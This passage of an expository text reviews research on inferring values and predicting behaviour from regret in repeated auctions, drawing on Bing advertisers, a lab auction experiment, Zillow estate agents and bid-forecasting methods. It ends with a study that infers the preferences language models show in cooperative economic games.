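Nekipelov and colleagues examined nine advertiser accounts on Bing for a week. All nine were in one industry and changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. The researchers chose accounts with frequent changes because these are more likely to use bidding software. Each account has many listings, which are ads with their own bids. The researchers applied the rule described earlier to each listing, minimizing regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. If the best fixed bid would have earned $100 and the advertiser earned $80, that share is 20%.

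In every account, about 30% of the listings had negative or almost zero regret. Regret on the other 70% was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40%, averaging about 20%. Nekipelov and colleagues think the software was still learning how to bid on many of these listings. The average bid was about 60% of the inferred value of a click.

These regrets are lower limits, because the true value of a click is unknown and the study uses the value that gives the advertiser the lowest regret. This rule tends to favour high values, so it may also exaggerate how far advertisers bid below their values.

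An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the values. Nisan and Noti used data from 120 people who played a simulated ad auction in groups of five. The auction ran 1,500 times, once a second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. Each auction sold five positions, which drew clicks 2%, 11%, 20%, 29% and 38% of the time. The experiment randomly assigned each player in a group a different value per click: 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins.

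Half the groups played a generalized second-price auction, commonly used by search engines, in which players pay just enough to keep their position. The other half played a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which sets prices so that bidding one's true value is always best. Within each format, half the groups knew their values and the other half had to work them out from their earnings.

In the last 750 auctions, players lost between 10% and 20% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, depending on the format and whether they knew their values. Losses varied much more between players, from less than 6% for those with the highest value to more than half for those with the lowest.

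Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value players were frustrated by repeatedly ending up in the worst positions, so they bid too much to win. Since the values were random, the players' education or character can't explain the difference. The gap is less dramatic in coins, though Nisan and Noti note that low-value players still lost somewhat more. If everyone in a VCG auction bid their true value, the lowest player would earn 0.42 coins per auction and the highest would earn 6.30 (an original calculation), so a low-value player can lose half of her potential earnings through quite small mistakes.

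The VCG results are especially relevant to the 2019 model because bidding one's true value is best in every VCG auction. The best fixed bid is therefore also the best bid in every round, and the two definitions of regret agree. The players' regret fell at first but had levelled off by the second half of the game. If it stayed at that level, total regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the 2019 bound would not be useful. But 25 minutes is too short to show whether people would improve with weeks of practice.

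People also seem to be worse than software at exploiting changes in an auction. None of the 60 players in the second-price auctions earned more than the best fixed bid would have, but some of the Bing listings did.

*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* studies bidding over a longer period, after Zillow, an American property website, replaced fixed advertising contracts with auctions in several local markets and gave estate agents a recommended bid. For each estate agent in six of the most active markets, the study infers the value at which her own bids have the least regret, then calculates what her regret would have been at that value if she had always followed the recommendation. This comparison favours her own bids, but about half of those who departed from the recommendation would still have had less regret if they had followed it.

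The estate agents at first used the recommended bid for fewer than half of their bid changes, but after more than five months they used it for almost all of them. An observer of such bidders would have to account for months of costly experiments.

### How close the inferred values come to the true ones

Nisan and Noti knew the players' values, so they could also check how well an observer can recover them. They compared the value that minimizes a player's regret with estimates from standard economic methods, using the last 750 auctions. They measured each error as a percentage of the true value and squared the errors before averaging them, which gave large errors more weight.

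| Auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Minimum regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Second-price | Minimum regret | 25.5% |
| Second-price | Best response to the other players' bids | 28.9% |
| Second-price | Equilibrium in every auction | 30.6% |

In the VCG auction, where honest bidding is optimal, the standard method takes the player's average bid as her value. Minimum regret did equally well without using the fact that honest bidding is optimal. In the second-price auction, minimum regret had the smallest error, but only its advantage over the equilibrium method was statistically significant. Only 13.3% of the auctions satisfied the equilibrium method's conditions, so Nisan and Noti had to adjust the recorded bids in the others.

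All the methods did badly for low-value players. In the VCG auction, the error was around 40% for players with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest. In the second-price auction, minimum regret overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, so it put a player's value of 21 coins at about 29, because she consistently bid as if clicks were worth more to her than they were. The estimate of 29 may still help to predict her next bid, but using it to choose bids for her would repeat her mistakes.

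The procedure that Nisan and Noti describe minimizes regret in coins. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* is therefore wrong to attribute this failure to a rule that minimizes regret as a share of value, which would favour high values. The paper also points out that estate agents can leave an auction that frustrates them, whereas the participants in the experiment were paid to stay. So low-value bidders may be less of a problem in real markets, where many of them drop out.

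Nisan and Noti got significantly better estimates by averaging all the candidate values, with more weight on those that implied less regret. This result supports the 2019 decision to keep a set of values instead of picking one. But it suggests that the volume vote loses information by counting every consistent vector equally, however much regret the vector implies.

### Predicting bids

To predict an advertiser's next bid, an observer needs to know how quickly she responds to new conditions as well as what a click is worth to her. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, estimate both. Their data covers thousands of advertisers on Bing over two weeks, for 13 popular keywords. It includes estimates of how many clicks each advertiser would have got with other bids, and at what price. Their main method has three steps:

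1. Estimate the click value by averaging many candidate values, with much more weight on those that imply little regret.
2. Assume that the advertiser moves her bid each hour in the direction that would have raised her utility in the previous hour. The steeper the slope of her utility at the current bid, the further she moves.
3. Fit the size of these moves to her past bids.

The rule for updating her bid is online gradient descent, a standard no-regret algorithm. The next bid is b + η × u′(b), where b is the current bid, u′(b) is the slope of her utility at that bid, and η is the fitted number that sets how strongly she reacts.

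Noti and Syrgkanis compared this method with four forecasting methods that use no data on clicks or prices. Three of them, a linear formula, a random forest and a small neural network, used the last two bids. The fourth, Facebook's Prophet, used trends and daily patterns in all the past bids. They also compared it with best reply, which uses the same estimated click value but assumes that the advertiser switches immediately to the bid that would have been best in the previous hour.

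The test under stable conditions used the first 90% of each advertiser's hours to fit the methods and the last 10% to test them. Some forecasts covered the whole test period, about 20 hours on average, without any new bids to learn from, and others covered only the next hour.

The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, excluding outliers. It also includes a test under changed conditions, explained below.

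| Method | Stable, whole period | Stable, next hour | Changed, whole period | Changed, next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient learner with estimated value | 12.0% | 8.0% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Linear formula | 10.7% | 8.0% | 22.1% | 10.4% |
| Random forest | 10.4% | 8.5% | 20.3% | 10.6% |
| Neural network | 11.7% | 8.0% | 22.6% | 9.2% |
| Prophet | 11.4% | 10.1% | 19.1% | 13.3% |

Under stable conditions, estimating what the advertiser wanted gave no advantage. The gradient learner forecast the next hour about as well as the best methods, but did slightly worse than the linear formula and the random forest over the whole period.

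### Why a change in conditions is the better test

When conditions are stable, an advertiser mostly repeats her past actions, so a forecaster can predict them without knowing her reasons. The frequency rule in the first section's example succeeded until a price changed. A change in conditions therefore distinguishes a model of what the agent wants from a record of what it did. Advertising platforms also need forecasts most when conditions change.

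Noti and Syrgkanis created such a test by fitting the methods to night-time bids and forecasting daytime bids. They used only days on which an advertiser's daytime bids were significantly higher than her night-time ones, which left 762 days from 260 advertisers. The gradient learner now had the lowest error. Over a whole day its error was 16.5%, against 19.1% for Prophet, the best of the methods that used only past bids. The gradient learner usually followed the bids up to their new level, whereas the others tended to stay near the lower bids they had learned from.

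Its advantage was smaller for next-hour predictions, because the other methods could then use the most recent daytime bids. The differences from the linear formula and the neural network weren't statistically significant.

Part of the gradient learner's advantage also came from receiving the latest data on clicks and prices throughout the day, which the standard forecasting methods didn't get. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network this data too, it went from being the worst method over a whole day to performing only slightly worse than the gradient learner. An observer in the 2019 model always sees the costs, so the fair comparison is with a method that also sees them, and in that comparison modelling the advertiser's values brought a modest benefit.

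The test is also milder than a change in auction rules. Night and day alternate, so the advertisers had probably experienced similar conditions before. All the changes were in the same direction, and the methods could learn from nights after the day they were forecasting. A new minimum price might produce a response that advertisers have never shown.

### Bidders react slowly

The best-reply method is the most similar of these to the volume vote, because both predict the choice that would be best given the inferred values. Its average error was 27.4% under stable conditions, more than twice that of the gradient learner. When conditions changed, its error was 19.7%, about the same as that of the methods that used only past bids.

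Noti and Syrgkanis tested two possible reasons. Assuming that advertisers respond to the whole history of prices, instead of just the last hour, reduced the error under stable conditions from 27.4% to 23.8%. Adding a penalty for moving far from the previous bid reduced it to 11.8%. Advertisers therefore seem to move gradually towards a better bid, and a forecaster must account for this even if it has estimated their values well.

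The volume vote has no such penalty. It allows for slow reactions when finding the values that fit the record, but then predicts the best arm as if the agent would switch at once. These errors measure the distance between the predicted bid and the actual one, so they don't show how much prediction regret the volume vote would have. Two bids that are far apart can win nearly the same clicks at nearly the same price.

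Noti and Syrgkanis also improved their forecasts by changing their assumptions about what advertisers want. In the basic model, an advertiser cares only about clicks and their cost. The new version adds a term for visibility, measured by her click rate as a share of the highest rate she could have got, and assumes that she has a target level. In the stable test, this reduced the average error from 12.0% to 10.8%. It helped for 68% of advertisers, but for 13% the error grew by more than a tenth, mainly because the extra parameters fitted noise in their past bids.

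The 2019 model could handle this preference more easily if each ad position is an arm. An advertiser who likes being at the top of the page then has a higher value for the top position, which the observer can learn without knowing the reason. A model with only a value per click can't represent this preference.

### Language models in games

The same kind of inference works on AI systems, which researchers can ask to make the same decision many times. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, observed the language models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games with a scripted partner and knew the partner's rule in advance. A game lasted one to five rounds, and in each round the model received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

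- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that costs the player more than it returns to her but raises the two players' total earnings.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution is too low.
- In the common-pool game, the number is how much effort to put into harvesting a shared resource, which can run out.

Choices also affected an environmental score, which didn't count towards anyone's earnings. Abels and colleagues assume that a model values the outcome of a game at

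m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + e × E,

where X is its own earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is the environmental score. The hidden numbers are m, the weight on money; a, the share of that weight that goes to the partner; q, the dislike of unequal earnings; and e, the weight on the environment. The sizes of m, q and e add up to 1.

A choice limits these numbers much as a purchase limits the values of arms. Suppose a model cares only about money, with weight a on its partner's and 1 − a on its own, and each token it contributes costs it 0.5 after the return and gives its partner 0.8. Contributing is worthwhile if 0.8a is greater than 0.5(1 − a), that is, if a is above about 0.38. If the model contributes nothing and makes no mistakes, a must be below that.

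Language models make mistakes, so Abels and colleagues also estimate how the models choose. Their description of the mistakes includes random errors, short-sighted planning, a lower weight on later rounds, and a tendency to repeat the previous action. It gives them a likelihood for every choice, which the 2019 method was designed to work without, but their results depend on whether the description is correct.

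The preferences inferred from the games differed from those the language models showed in 15 economic choice tasks, ten of them established and five designed for the study. In the tasks, all three models gave the partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, and they gave the environment a high weight. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings and less weight to the environment than in the tasks. In every game, an observer who had learned the models' values from the tasks would have predicted lower earnings for the models than they got.

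In a second set of runs, the instructions specified what the models should care about, using 24 profiles. The inferred preferences matched the instructions fairly closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the game. But the same instruction could have different effects in different games. When the instructions were to care only about the environment, which should give it a weight of 1, the average inferred weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

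Abels and colleagues then predicted choices in scenarios they hadn't used for fitting. Their full model generally did better than one that assumed the language models pursued their instructed preferences perfectly. It also did better on most measures than a version that estimated the preferences but assumed almost no mistakes. The 2019 method with a budget of zero makes a similar assumption, so these results are a reason to allow language models some regret.

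Without refitting, a model fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the language model perfectly pursued its instructed preferences. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two. Predicting across games is a harder test than the change from night to day on Bing, because the rules change. However, the new games used the same kinds of outcomes, and the language models were always told how their partners would behave.

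### Whether language models keep their regret low

Abels and colleagues don't measure regret, so their results only partly test the assumption behind the regret budget. The results show that language models depart from the best choice, but not how much utility the models lose by doing so or whether that loss shrinks with experience.

In their set-up, every game began with a fresh context, so the models couldn't learn from earlier games. A model's average loss per game will therefore stay about the same, and its total regret will grow in proportion to the number of games. With such an agent, as explained earlier, more data never removes the slack, and the newer predictors have more useful guarantees than the volume vote.

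A language model that can see its earlier choices and their results might improve, as the human bidders did at first. Researchers could test this directly by assigning the payoffs, letting a model play hundreds of rounds with changing costs in a single context, and checking whether its average regret keeps falling.
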